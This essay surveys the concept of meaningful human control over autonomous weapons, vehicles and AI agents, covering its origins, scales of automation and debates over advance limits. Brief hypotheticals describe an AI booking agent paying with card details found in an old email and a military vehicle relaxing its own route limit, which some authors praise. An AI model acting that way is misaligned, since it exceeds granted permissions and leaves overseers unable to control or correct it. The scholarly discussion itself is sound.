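# Meaningful human control as machines become more autonomous: how control can fall and still count

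## Where the demand for meaningful human control came from

Meaningful human control is the principle that people should have real, not just nominal, control over what autonomous machines do. The British organisation Article 36, which campaigns on the law of weapons, introduced the phrase in 2013 in the debate about autonomous weapons. Researchers have since applied it to self-driving cars, medical software and artificial intelligence (AI) in general. The phrase has no settled definition. Most people who use it agree that no machine should apply force with nobody in charge, and that someone who approves whatever a computer suggests is not really in charge. They disagree about how much more is required.

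### Autonomy and the loop

*Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, defines autonomy as a machine's ability to operate without human supervision. Its example of a low level of autonomy is an aircraft that can return to base by itself after a malfunction. In this engineering sense, a system's autonomy is the range of tasks and choices it carries out without human input while it runs. This is more modest than the philosophical sense, in which an autonomous being governs itself, and it doesn't imply free will or moral agency. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, whom the report quotes, distinguishes autonomous machines from automatic ones by their surroundings. Both follow a program, but a robot arm painting cars repeats a fixed sequence in a tidy factory, while an autonomous robot works in open, unstructured places and adjusts to what its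 sensors detect.

The word applies to things as different as a weapon, a car and a piece of software. The weapon is the SMArt 155, an artillery shell with sensors. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) explains how such shells work. Shortly before launch, a commander chooses the area the shell will search. After the shell is released, its sensors scan that area for anything that matches a stored description, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and it strikes the first match. The commander does not choose which object it strikes, and a tractor or a school bus also has a warm engine.

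The car comes from *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021). It keeps its lane, detects and responds to other road users, and normally completes a whole trip without the driver's help. The driver need not hold the wheel but must stay alert and take over when the car gives a warning message and a loud signal. The car does not check whether the driver is paying attention.

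An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that takes a goal in ordinary words and works towards it over many steps. If a user asks one to book a holiday, it searches, compares prices, fills in forms and pays, and the user may see nothing until the receipt arrives. Any limits come from the permissions the user gave it at the start, such as a spending cap.

People may hand over the choice of an object within a fixed area, the handling of a vehicle for an hour, or the whole route from a goal to its completion, including steps they never thought of. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues note in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) that writers on the subject generally treat autonomy as a spectrum. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues doubt that a single ordered scale is adequate, because it ignores context and differences of function. Weapons are usually classed as autonomous if they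 choose their own targets. Since 2012 the US defence department has counted a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further input from a human operator. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the department's 2023 revision kept this definition and dropped only the word "human".

Military writers describe a person's role by its position relative to a decision "loop". With a human *in* the loop, the system acts only when a person commands it to, as with a remotely piloted drone whose crew decides when to fire. With a human *on* the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can override it. With the human *off* the loop (Human Rights Watch writes "out of"), a person can neither command nor override the system once it is running. The driver of the car above is on the loop, and the commander who fired the shell is off it. The holiday agent's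 user could be in, on or off the loop, depending on whether they confirm each payment, watch the screen, or leave it running unattended.

These labels describe a person's place in the process but not how much the person can do. The operator of Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, is in the loop but must decide almost instantly whether to fire when the system recommends a response. The operator of the US Army's C-RAM, a gun that destroys incoming shells, has about half a second to overrule it, according to the defence analyst Peter W. Singer, whom Human Rights Watch quotes. The organisation therefore counts a weapon as fully autonomous if a human is on the loop but supervises so little that they are effectively out of it.

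### A pledge and an adjective

*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, traces talk of "human control" over weapons to a 2010 statement by a group of experts in Berlin, who warned of losing human control over lethal force, and to the US directive of November 2012. The word "meaningful" came out of a British argument a few months later.

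On 26 March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Article 36 welcomed the pledge but thought it nearly empty. Its reply, *Killer Robots* (2013), compared the pledge with a 2011 doctrine note from the minister's own department. The note described a drone that reports possible targets to a supervisor. According to the note, letting the drone fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and would be "entirely legal" provided the controlling system had properly assessed the principles of the law of war.

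A government could hold both positions because almost anything can pass for human control. Article 36 observed that nobody envisaged a fully autonomous weapon for which no human had set at least some mission parameters. If setting parameters is enough, the pledge rules nothing out. So the organisation asked for *meaningful* human control over each individual attack and listed its minimum requirements. Operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, why an object has been suggested as a target, the mission's aims and the weapon's likely effects. A human operator has to start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the consequences.

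The paper appeared on 23 April, the day Article 36 hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (Article 36, *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight*, 2013). Richard Moyes, the organisation's managing partner, coined the phrase, according to Heather Roff in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*. Roff, a scholar of autonomous weapons, worked with Moyes on the idea from 2014.

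### Two premises

By November 2013 Article 36 was putting two imaginary cases to diplomats in Geneva. One was a weapon that roams at will, killing people without reporting back to anyone; no state, the organisation thought, was likely to defend that. The other was a person who presses a "fire" button every time a light comes on and has no other information. A later background paper by Moyes, Article 36's *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016), turned the cases into premises:

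- People broadly regard it as unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control whatsoever.
- A human who simply presses a "fire" button when a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise human control in a substantive sense.

From these Moyes concluded that some human control is necessary and that it must be in some way substantial.

The premise about machines with no human control states a widely shared opinion without arguing for it. Accepting it commits a government to very little, since whoever launches a weapon has already exercised some control over it. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the button case. The person at the button is in the loop in the strictest sense, because nothing fires until they act. But they don't know what the target is, why the computer picked it, or who is standing nearby. A relay that closes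 whenever the light comes on could replace them, and the same shots would follow. Unlike the relay, the person could refuse to fire, but they would have no grounds for refusing one shot and allowing the next.

Counting how often a human has to act therefore does not measure control. Article 36 allowed that when an artillery shell searches a small, fixed area for a short time, a commander should be able to know what else in the area might be hit, and so apply the law. It did not declare such shells acceptable, but a commander with no say after launch may still understand what is about to happen far better than an operator who approves every shot.

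The two premises do not establish how much human control is enough. Someone who accepts both could consider a trained operator's ten-second look at a screen sufficient, or could demand an hour's deliberation with a lawyer present.

### Why the threshold stayed open

Moyes and Roff left that gap on purpose. In Moyes's account, "meaningful" expresses a threshold, and the word mainly signals that the necessary form of control still needs defining. "Appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" could also have served, and each would have been just as vague until states defined it. Moyes preferred "meaningful" because it is general, rests on a principle rather than on outcomes, and suggests human meaning instead of something administrative or technical.

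Roff and Moyes (2016) write in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that the particulars had stayed open "so as to foster conversation and agreement". They expected the eventual line to be political, not purely technical. They listed several matters for negotiation, including what exactly the control is over, how much of it people can program into a machine in advance, and whether there is a fundamental threshold at all. Roff later recalled, in the essay on the phrase's history, that Moyes privately described the phrase as a "political concept" for getting states to the negotiating table.

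Many states at a UN meeting in May 2014 welcomed the idea of meaningful human control as a basis for discussion, UNIDIR reported, while others wanted more study. The institute also suggested that a precise definition might be unnecessary, since the law of war already relies on terms such as "unnecessary suffering" that its treaties do not define. The comparison is limited because states have not yet bound themselves to meaningful human control, as they had to those terms.

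The phrase's openness led to conflicting interpretations. Holland Michel (2026) writes in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons* that some who want a total ban take meaningful control to imply a hand directly on the trigger, while others think an engineer who codes part of the targeting software has already exercised some of it. Holland Michel, a critic of the phrase, concludes that "meaningful" is too vague to be of practical use. The diplomatic record gives this some support. In November 2026, states agreed only to keep discussing a possible accord until 2028, as ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). But replacing the adjective may not solve the problem. The UN expert group has meanwhile moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is no easier to measure, as Moyes had predicted of any substitute.

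Roff has a different complaint, that people misread the phrase as meaning physical control. Roff argues that no one has physical control of an arrow after its release either, and that the phrase refers to the processes and rules by which people manage the use of force. This is in slight tension with the 2013 demand for a positive action by an operator, but the two are compatible if the action starts an attack and need not steer every shot within it.

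### From weapons to software

The button case isn't specific to weapons, which probably helps explain why the idea spread to other fields. In 2018 two philosophers, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, built a general theory on it that links control to moral responsibility. By 2021 Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues could cite discussions of meaningful human control in automated cars, convoys of self-driving lorries, surgical robots, medical diagnosis and social media moderation.

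Their second example, after the car, is hiring. An employer buys software that scores recorded job interviews by the candidates' facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice. The employer sets a pass mark and receives a list of successful candidates, but nobody explains how the scores arise. This is roughly the position that Article 36 found inadequate in 2013, though the people affected here are rejected applicants rather than casualties.

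In medicine, people more often worry that a human decision won't take effect. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) give the example of a doctor who disagrees with a diagnostic program's conclusion. They say the system must let the doctor change the result, and the change must take effect. They would give people more authority where the risk is higher. Software could do routine data entry alone and recommend products under supervision, but people would make the final decisions for surgical robots and autonomous weapons.

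Writers on advanced AI have the same concern at a larger scale. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that a person may approve a decision without being able to evaluate it, and that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to run essential services afterwards. But it also says that effective control does not require a person to approve every action.

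The law of war already recognises an attack as a unit, so the demand for control over each attack at least applies to something definite. A car journey or a week of an AI agent's work is harder to divide into units, and the harm may build up over many small steps that would each look harmless to a supervisor.

In every one of these fields, people build autonomous systems so that they can do less of the control themselves. Human Rights Watch found this aim in a US defence department plan for "gradually reducing the degree of human control and decision making" that unmanned forces need. Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Modern War Institute, argues that requiring a human to authorise each strike would count as meaningful human control but would cancel the advantage of having an autonomous weapon. Hepworth and colleagues go further and argue that the whole concept assumes closely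 managed machines with little autonomy.

Article 36 accepts that control comes in degrees. In a 2016 paper, Moyes accepts that, in equally complex surroundings, a machine that operates over a larger area or for longer is under less human control. But the example of the person at the fire button shows that control can shrink until it exists only in appearance. If autonomy means handing tasks to machines, how can human control shrink and still be real?

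## In what sense control falls when autonomy rises

The claim that human control can shrink and still be real rests on a short argument:

1. The more autonomy a system has, the more choices it makes without human input.
2. Human control over the system therefore falls as its autonomy rises.
3. Human control is meaningful if it meets a certain standard.
4. A reduced amount of control can still meet that standard.

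Each of these premises has been rejected by someone. Nathan Wood (2026), a researcher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that machines don't make choices; they take an input, execute a process and give an output. But the argument still holds without the word "chooses", because the first premise requires only that no person picked out the target, and that is true whether or not the weapon chose it.

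The step from autonomy to falling control is easier to dispute. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that good design can give people a great deal of both automation and control. Holland Michel, who finds "meaningful" too vague for practical use, would doubt that there is any standard to meet, and Hepworth and colleagues think control is the wrong thing to demand. Human Rights Watch would object to the idea that less control can be enough. Wood quotes its 2016 demand that people control "individual attacks, not simply overall operations". The organisation could accept that control varies above that minimum, but not that a commander who controls only the operation has enough.

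Another weakness is that the argument needs "control" to mean the same thing in the three of its four premises that use the word. Suppose control falls in the sense that a person approves fewer actions, but the standard for meaningful control concerns how well that person understands the system. Then the fall has no bearing on the standard, and it makes little sense to ask whether the reduced amount is enough.

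### Five quantities with one name

People use "control" for at least five quantities. The first is the share of a system's acts that a person decides, which is 100 per cent for someone who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on and zero for an artillery shell after launch. The second is the time a person has for each act, such as the half second in which the operator of a C-RAM gun can overrule it. The third is the power to stop the system, which drivers have over lane-keeping but not over airbags. The fourth is how far a person has narrowed the range of possible outcomes. Wood gives the physical examples of a weapon carrying a single grenade, which can't bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles, which can't attack a city fifty miles away. The fifth is how closely what happens matches what the person wanted.

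More autonomy reduces the share of acts a person decides, almost by definition. Its effect on the other quantities depends on the design.

When an office's heating becomes more autonomous, the occupant can decide less and yet be more comfortable. With a plain electric heater, the occupant decides every change by flicking a switch, and the room is usually a bit too hot or too cold. Wood describes a thermostat set to 72°F (about 22°C), which turns the heating and cooling on and off as needed, so the occupant decides only the target. Wood then imagines a smarter model that uses sensors to estimate how warm the occupant feels, and machine learning to improve the estimate. If the occupant puts on a thick sweater, or the sun comes through the window, this model changes the air temperature so that the room still feels like 72°F. The occupant then no longer decides even how warm the air is.

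The smart thermostat lets the air temperature vary more than the plain one does, but it keeps the felt temperature within a narrower range. Whether it leaves more outcomes open depends on which temperature we measure.

Wood then supposes that a colleague visits who has a medical condition and may fall ill in a cold room. The occupant is wearing the sweater, so the thermostat cools the office. Wood even supposes that the occupant can change the settings only early in the morning, and so cannot stop the device for the rest of the day. Wood argues that the thermostat is still under meaningful human control and that the occupant has simply failed to plan for the guest.

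That seems right about the blame but less clearly so about the control. The cold room fits the wish that the device serves but conflicts with the same person's wish not to harm a colleague. Anyone who measures control by fit has to say whose wishes count, and which ones. Theories of control as responsiveness to human reasons are meant to solve this problem.

Roboticists have also measured people's feeling of being in control. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), people used an assistive robot at five levels of automation and rated their sense of agency on four questions. Scores on all four fell as automation increased, and follow-up tests suggested that most of the difference lay in the middle of the range. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a paper on household robots, reports that robotics researchers have widely observed the same pattern. But it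 adds that making a robot more independent need not reduce the user's power to decide, for example if users can program the robot themselves.

This is decent evidence that people feel less in control as autonomy rises, but that feeling is a poor guide to the other senses of control. Lift passengers, as Shneiderman remarks, think of themselves as operating the lift, but they have no say in how it brakes.

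### The ten levels

The habit of treating automation and control as opposites owes much to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). The report reviews how people operate submersibles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and what happens as a computer takes over more of the work. Its list of ten levels of automation is widely cited, and Shneiderman reprints a later version of it.

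At level 1 the person does everything without help. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a full set of options, then a shortlist, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 up the computer acts by itself. At level 7 it always reports afterwards, at level 8 only on request, and at level 9 only if its program requires it. At level 10 it ignores the person.

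Different aspects of control change at different points on the list. The lower levels differ in how far the computer narrows the person's options. Between levels 5 and 6, silence changes from refusal to consent. At levels 7, 8 and 9 the computer has already acted, and the levels differ only in what the person finds out. A higher level also doesn't always mean less control. Someone with a day to veto a plan, at level 6, may have more control over the result than an Iron Dome operator who must approve an interception almost instantly, at level 5.

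Sheridan helped make the scale more flexible in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which proposed a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. The framework gives separate levels to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A diagnostic program could then rate high for reading scans and low for treating patients. Parasuraman and his colleagues also stressed that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing it, a change that a scale of how much the human has given up can't show.

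According to Shneiderman, Sheridan said in the same year that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. A 2012 report for the US Defense Science Board described levels of autonomy as attractive but unproductive as a scientific basis for planning development.

Single scales are still in use. The car industry has six levels, from no automation to full autonomy. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), a study of how much autonomy software developers give to AI, uses five levels and assigns each task a single one so that very different tasks can be compared. Between the third and fourth levels, the developer's sign-off changes from required to optional. That boundary is real, because it determines who has the last word before a result takes effect. A scale like this can record who decides and who acts, but it is a mistake to read it as a measure of control in every other sense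 too.

### What a supervisor still does

Sheridan also gave a more useful account, in which people stop operating a process as machines take over and start supervising the machine that operates it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) lists the five functions Sheridan assigned to this supervisor: plan the task, teach the machine the plan, monitor the machine, intervene when necessary, and learn from the result. Sheridan's *Automation* lists six, adding the diagnosis of problems and calling teaching "programming". In the same essay, Sheridan dismisses as "silly" the idea that automation and human intelligence exclude each other.

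The user of a holiday-booking agent plans the trip, teaches the agent by stating a goal and a spending cap, monitors it by watching the screen, intervenes by closing the window, and learns from the receipt that the cap should be lower next time. Only monitoring and intervening happen while the agent is running. Writers on the subject call control at that stage contemporaneous control, as opposed to the advance control that people exercise through goals and limits.

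Baum and colleagues argue that as automation increases, supervision shifts from the run itself to what comes before and after it. Monitoring is the hardest function to perform well for long, because attention drifts and people get used to anomalies. It also takes time, so the more closely the user watches the agent book a holiday, the less time the agent saves. But the user can put more effort into planning, teaching and learning without slowing the agent down.

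However, effort spent beforehand doesn't always give the user control. Baum and colleagues compare the arrangement to a manager who sets goals and limits, leaves an employee to work, and assesses the outcome. The manager can ask whether the employee sees why something matters and correct any misunderstanding. The employee has also learned much of what the manager wants through training and working in the organisation. A user can't count on any of this with an AI agent, and so has to spell out much that a manager could leave unsaid. A user who doesn't know this may plan a task carefully and still have little idea what the agent will do.

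### Shneiderman's second dimension

Shneiderman's remedy for the ten levels was to draw human control and automation as separate axes, so that a system can have any combination of the two. Airbags and pacemakers have high automation and little human control, because there is no time for any. Bicycles and pianos have little automation and much human control, because people want to master them. Clocks, mousetraps and land mines have little of either. A phone camera has much of both. It adjusts the focus and exposure and compensates for shaky hands, while the user previews the picture, chooses the moment and can touch the screen to move the focus.

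Shneiderman works the idea out most fully for devices that give pain relief to patients after surgery:

| | Little automation | Much automation |
|---|---|---|
| **Much human control** | The patient squeezes a trigger for a dose. A lock blocks further doses for 6 to 10 minutes. | The patient squeezes a trigger, and software sets the dose from data about the patient and the disease. The device explains its limits, and a hospital centre oversees hundreds of such pumps. |
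| **Little human control** | A drip delivers a fixed dose at regular intervals. | A machine varies the dose by time of day, activity and body sensors, none of which detect the pain the patient feels. |

The pump in the top right is Shneiderman's recommendation, and it seems the best of the four. But with the simpler trigger pump beside it, the patient controls both the timing and the amount of medicine, within the limits of the lock. With the recommended pump, software picks the amount, so the patient makes a smaller share of the decisions. In return, the dose fits the patient's need better, the patient understands the device better, and the hospital can spot a failure more easily. The example shows that people can lose some control in one sense and gain more in others, and that they may be glad of the exchange.

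Shneiderman acknowledges that researchers still need objective measures of control and autonomy, so for now designers use their own judgement to place a system on the diagram. The most persuasive examples are also fairly easy cases. A camera handles focus and exposure, which most users don't care to set, and leaves them to choose what to photograph. It would be harder to place a camera that moved around by itself and took whatever pictures it predicted its owner would like. Shneiderman says that complex and poorly understood tasks need both high automation and high control, and that designs for them are still at the research frontier.

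The diagram does establish that more human control isn't always better. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), which restates the framework, treats over-automation and over-control as separate failures. Shneiderman's example of too much automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed. Its designers believed that an automatic flight-control system could not fail, left it out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it. To guard against too much human control, jet engines have a lock that prevents pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a sensor in the landing gear detects the ground. The lock reduces pilots' control in the sense that they can do fewer things, but hardly anyone would want it removed.

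Liu and Xu, drawing on Shneiderman, conclude that meaningful human control becomes more crucial as systems gain autonomy. It is plausible that the need for control grows, but control can disappear at the same time, so it doesn't follow that there will be enough.

### Command in place of control

Unlike Shneiderman, Hepworth and colleagues see an inherent conflict between control and autonomy, and they propose replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". They define meaningful human control as a supervisory relationship in which a human operator directly oversees a system's actions and can intervene. In war, a permanent radio link for this supervision gives the enemy something to jam, and a weapon that waits for its operator may be slower than one that doesn't.

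The scholar S. K. Devitt introduced the new phrase in 2023 for limits that people set in advance, modelled on the directives patients write about their future medical care. Hepworth and colleagues tie it instead to mission command, a doctrine that many Western armies say they follow. Under this doctrine, the commander states the purpose of an operation, the limits and the acceptable risk, and leaves subordinates to work out how to achieve that purpose.

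In their fictional illustration, a soldier lies wounded, and missiles in the area make it too dangerous to send an aircraft. The commander chooses an uncrewed ground vehicle, which offers three routes to the field hospital. The commander picks one that is partly under trees, ranks concealment above speed, and orders the vehicle to report with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the travel time. A fallen tree then blocks the track. The detour would add 7 per cent, so the vehicle tries to report, but it is in a communications dead zone and the message fails. It takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of this partway through and approves it, and the soldier reaches surgery.

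Much of what the commander does here is setting rules, which Roff already counts as control, so to that extent the disagreement is about the word "control". The detour raises the more substantial question of whether a machine should be able to relax its own limits. The vehicle relaxed a limit that conflicted with its purpose, and Hepworth and colleagues count that as a success, like a good subordinate showing initiative. Wood has firmer limits in mind. A weapon programmed to switch itself off after an hour does so however the battle is going, unless it malfunctions. The soldier's survival makes the vehicle's choice easy to defend, but if the detour had led into an ambush, the commander would have had to answer for a route they never approved.

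Hepworth and colleagues also reverse the usual relation between autonomy and human authority. They argue that meaningful command requires greater autonomy, because a robot capable of only a few actions can't work from a statement of purpose. Control remains in their formula, "human command, AI-supported control", which leaves the purpose and the final authority with a person and passes much of the execution to the machine.

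Replacing "control" with "command" may well suit armies, which already assign responsibility through command. But command, like control, can exist in name only. A commander who gives a machine a purpose without knowing its limitations is not much better placed than the person at the fire button. Hepworth and colleagues recognise this, since they ask for realistic training and for a machine that confirms its orders. Those are requirements for making command meaningful, so the new term still leaves open the question of what "meaningful" requires.

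### Three coherent versions of the claim

If control is a single quantity, it can fall and still be meaningful as long as it stays at or above a minimum, below which using the system is unacceptable. This fits Moyes's point that each increase in the area a weapon searches or the time it runs takes away some control, and at some point too little remains.

Nobody has a scale for *C* or an agreed value for *m*, so each extension in a long series could seem harmless. A rule-maker could partly solve this by setting separate minimum requirements, such as a number of seconds for each decision and a working stop button. People could still disagree about how low each requirement could acceptably be set.

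Control may instead move to a different time or person. Wood borrows the writer Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people define the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon executes them. Someone can leave the firing loop and still write the policy, though critics dispute whether limits set in advance are enough. Control can also pass to other people. Shneiderman expects drivers to eventually need less control as regional centres supervise thousands of cars, the way air traffic controllers supervise aircraft.

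This version is fairly easy to check, unlike a minimum on an imaginary scale. Somebody should be able to name who now has control and say what that person can do with it. The risk is that nobody ends up with control, because the driver assumes that the centre has it and the centre assumes that the manufacturer does.

The claim also makes sense if one kind of control falls but the kind that matters does not. The smart thermostat is an example, provided that what matters is how well the outcome fits the occupant's wishes. Fit alone isn't enough for control, however, because it can come about by luck. A heater with a broken dial might happen to keep a room at exactly the temperature its owner likes, but the owner has no control over it, because the room would have been just as warm if the owner had wanted it cooler. Control also requires that the outcome would change if the person's wishes did.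 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven made a condition of this sort, which they call tracking, central to their theory of meaningful human control.

Applying these versions to the same machine can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a holiday-booking agent books exactly the trip its user wanted, and would have booked a different one if the user had wanted that, but pays with a credit card whose details it found in an old email. The outcome closely follows the user's wishes, but neither the user nor anyone else set a rule about the card, so control over that step hasn't shifted elsewhere.

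## Must a person control each act, or can limits set in advance be enough?

People can exercise some control over a machine before it acts, but they disagree about whether all control can be exercised then. The dispute is mostly about weapons. UNIDIR noted in 2014 that people were demanding meaningful human control without saying what they wanted controlled. They could mean the weapon, its "critical functions" of choosing and attacking targets, or each attack. Someone who sets a weapon's limits and then lets it go has some control over the weapon, but it is much less clear whether they also control its attacks.

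### The case for judging each attack

The legal argument rests on the duties that the law of war places on people. In Article 36's 2016 paper, Moyes cites Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to verify the target, choose the means of attacking it, and call the attack off in certain circumstances. The target must also offer a military advantage at the time. Moyes infers that a person must judge a particular target in the circumstances of the moment and have enough control to act on that judgement.

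Better software would not remove this duty. In Moyes's view, a weapon that fires at the heat pattern of an armoured vehicle carries out a process that a commander took into account when deciding whether the attack was legal. The weapon itself does not apply the law, so the argument doesn't depend on any prediction about what AI will be able to do.

The duty to keep civilian harm proportionate shows that a person is supposed to contribute judgement. Expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and Article 36 observed in 2013 that nobody can say in general how much harm is excessive. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, Human Rights Watch's 2016 memorandum to diplomats, describes proportionality as a case-by-case judgement, traditionally based on what a reasonable commander would do. A commander might accept some risk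 to a farmhouse to stop a tank that is shelling a village, but not to destroy the same tank after it has broken down and its crew has left.

Circumstances can also change after launch. People may enter the area, vehicles may leave it, and the commander may no longer want the attack. Moyes therefore says that a system running for a long time may need some way for a person to intervene in time, such as by stopping it.

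Human Rights Watch adds a moral argument. People can apply broad principles and past experience to a particular situation, and they tend to feel the weight of killing. Empathy can restrain them, but only if they control whom to target and when to fire. The memorandum quotes Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, who objected that delegating the decision rules out "a moment of deliberation in those cases where it may be feasible".

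On this view, a commander who gives a weapon general permission to attack any armoured vehicle it finds tonight has not decided that the crew of a particular vehicle should die. An officer who orders the shelling of a trench hasn't considered each soldier in it either, but has decided to attack that particular trench and whoever is in it now. The moral argument therefore supports having a person judge each attack better than it supports having a person judge each victim.

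Human Rights Watch also points out that states have banned weapons partly because people could not control them. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits anti-personnel mines that their victims set off, but not mines that a soldier detonates by remote control, so it is a good precedent for requiring human control at the time of each attack. An older treaty in the same memorandum seems to support the view that limits set in advance can be enough. The Hague Convention of 1907 let navies lay unanchored contact mines if the mines became harmless within an hour after the person laying them lost control. Nobody chose which ship a mine would hit during that hour, and the states accepted a time limit instead.

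Article 36 does not ask for a person to approve every shot. It accepts that one attack can involve several strikes on several objects, provided the attack has some boundary in space and time. Without that boundary, a commander could approve a large operation as lawful on balance even though many of the strikes within it were unlawful. Moyes gives the example of a weapon that attacks each vehicle in a group of fighting vehicles, which might be acceptable if the vehicles are in a fairly small area that the commander knows. As the group spreads out, the commander knows less about what surrounds each vehicle, and at some point can't make a reasonable legal judgement. Moyes does not say where that point lies and thinks the law alone doesn't settle it.

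Controlling each attack is not quite the same as controlling it while it happens, because a commander can judge an attack carefully and then launch a weapon that nobody can recall.

### Before, during and after a conflict

Roff and Moyes divide control into three stages. Before a conflict, people design, buy and test weapons and train those who will use them. During the conflict, commanders weigh what they expect a weapon to do in a particular place against the risk of unwanted results. Afterwards, investigators and courts work out who was responsible. Each stage affects the others. A commander can't predict a weapon's behaviour without guidance from its makers on where it works properly, and the prospect of an inquiry gives the commander and the makers a reason to take care. *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2020), by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, instead divides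 control by subject, into decision-making, technological and operational components.

Human judgement in the early stages might seem to be enough, and Israel has taken roughly this position at the UN. According to Human Rights Watch, it argued that a requirement of meaningful human control is unnecessary because people already exercise appropriate judgement when they design, test and deploy weapons.

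Roff and Moyes argue that a human must control each attack. Armies distinguish the tactical level of particular fights from the operational level of campaigns and the strategic level of the whole war. Roff and Moyes place the duty to control attacks at the tactical level, so orders from higher up don't meet it. They also argue that a weapon may not move from one attack to the next unless a human orders it to.

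They are more flexible about intervention while a system is running. They want some feature that makes timely intervention possible, but allow that "another system, process, or human" could intervene, and that "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days. No person can react in a picosecond, so for very fast systems they seem to accept an automatic cut-out that people designed beforehand, which is a form of advance control.

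### A ban in disguise?

Wood defends the use of some off-the-loop weapons. The argument, which appeared online in November 2025, runs roughly as follows:

1. If meaningful control requires a person to direct or oversee each attack as it happens, no off-the-loop weapon can be under meaningful control.
2. Armed forces already use such weapons without much objection, for example to shoot down missiles.
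3. So meaningful control must be possible without oversight during the attack.
4. People can achieve it by restricting beforehand what a weapon can do, until its behaviour closely follows what they intend.

Wood calls the strict requirement a "ban in disguise". A government might endorse meaningful human control because it sounds reasonable, and later discover that it had given up a whole class of weapons. This complaint hardly applies to Human Rights Watch, as Wood partly acknowledges. The subtitle of its *Making the Case* (2016) refers to "the need for a preemptive ban", and the organisation was still pressing for a treaty in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

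Missile defences are a less decisive example than they seem, because accounts of the human role in them differ. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries with automatic defences against missiles, rockets or aircraft. They describe a human "on the loop", who supervises such a system in real time and can turn it off. Wood says that these defences, and the systems that protect vehicles from incoming fire, often don't require anyone in or on the loop.

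Article 36's version of the demand need not exclude ship-mounted systems. In 2013 it reported that these systems are usually justified on the grounds that the operator understands the sensor and controls where it operates or for how long. A captain who switches the system on against an approaching salvo has arguably judged one engagement, even if the system then destroys many missiles.

Wood also objects that a rule about individual attacks could outlaw shells that scatter several warheads, if each warhead's strike counts as an attack. Article 36 doesn't count attacks that way. Wood's examples of fire-and-forget missiles and long-range artillery are stronger. Nobody can oversee these weapons up to the moment of impact, and few people think their use is always wrong. The examples are good evidence against requiring a person to watch or approve every strike, but weaker evidence against requiring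 a person to judge each attack before it begins.

### The weapon that can't recognise a tractor

Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound, and ground vibrations to detect whether an object has the profile of a tank and a powerful engine. It can reliably distinguish a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. Two existing munitions, the Brimstone missile and the Brilliant Anti-Tank submunition, use these kinds of sensors.

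The weapon would be dangerous on a working farm. Wood's answer is to combine limits, each of which removes some of the possible outcomes:

| Limit | What it removes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, such as a short range and a single warhead | Strikes beyond the range, and any second strike | The weapon hits the wrong heavy vehicle nearby |
| Target type: the profile of a tank and a powerful engine | Deliberate strikes on cars | It takes a bulldozer for a tank |
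| Place: no farmland or building sites | Most encounters with heavy civilian machines | A bulldozer crosses the area on its way elsewhere |
| Time: only at night | Machines whose drivers have gone home | A driver is working late |
| Extra checks: a camera and a list of markings not to strike | Machines that the camera recognises | Fog or smoke hides the markings |

No single limit makes the weapon safe, but together they compensate for its main weakness. They can also interfere with each other. A tank causes little vibration on soft ground, so if the user requires every sensor to agree, the weapon may attack nothing. Switching off the vibration sensor solves that problem but removes one of the checks. The user has to know this before launch. The weapon doesn't need to understand why tractors matter, and Wood rejects theories that require a machine to respond to moral reasons.

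The weapon may still hit a bulldozer. Wood compares the weapon's user to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing that civilians might be inside. If the throw was justified and civilians die, the soldier was unlucky but still controlled the grenade. Wood argues that people never fully control outcomes, only the actions and processes they set in motion.

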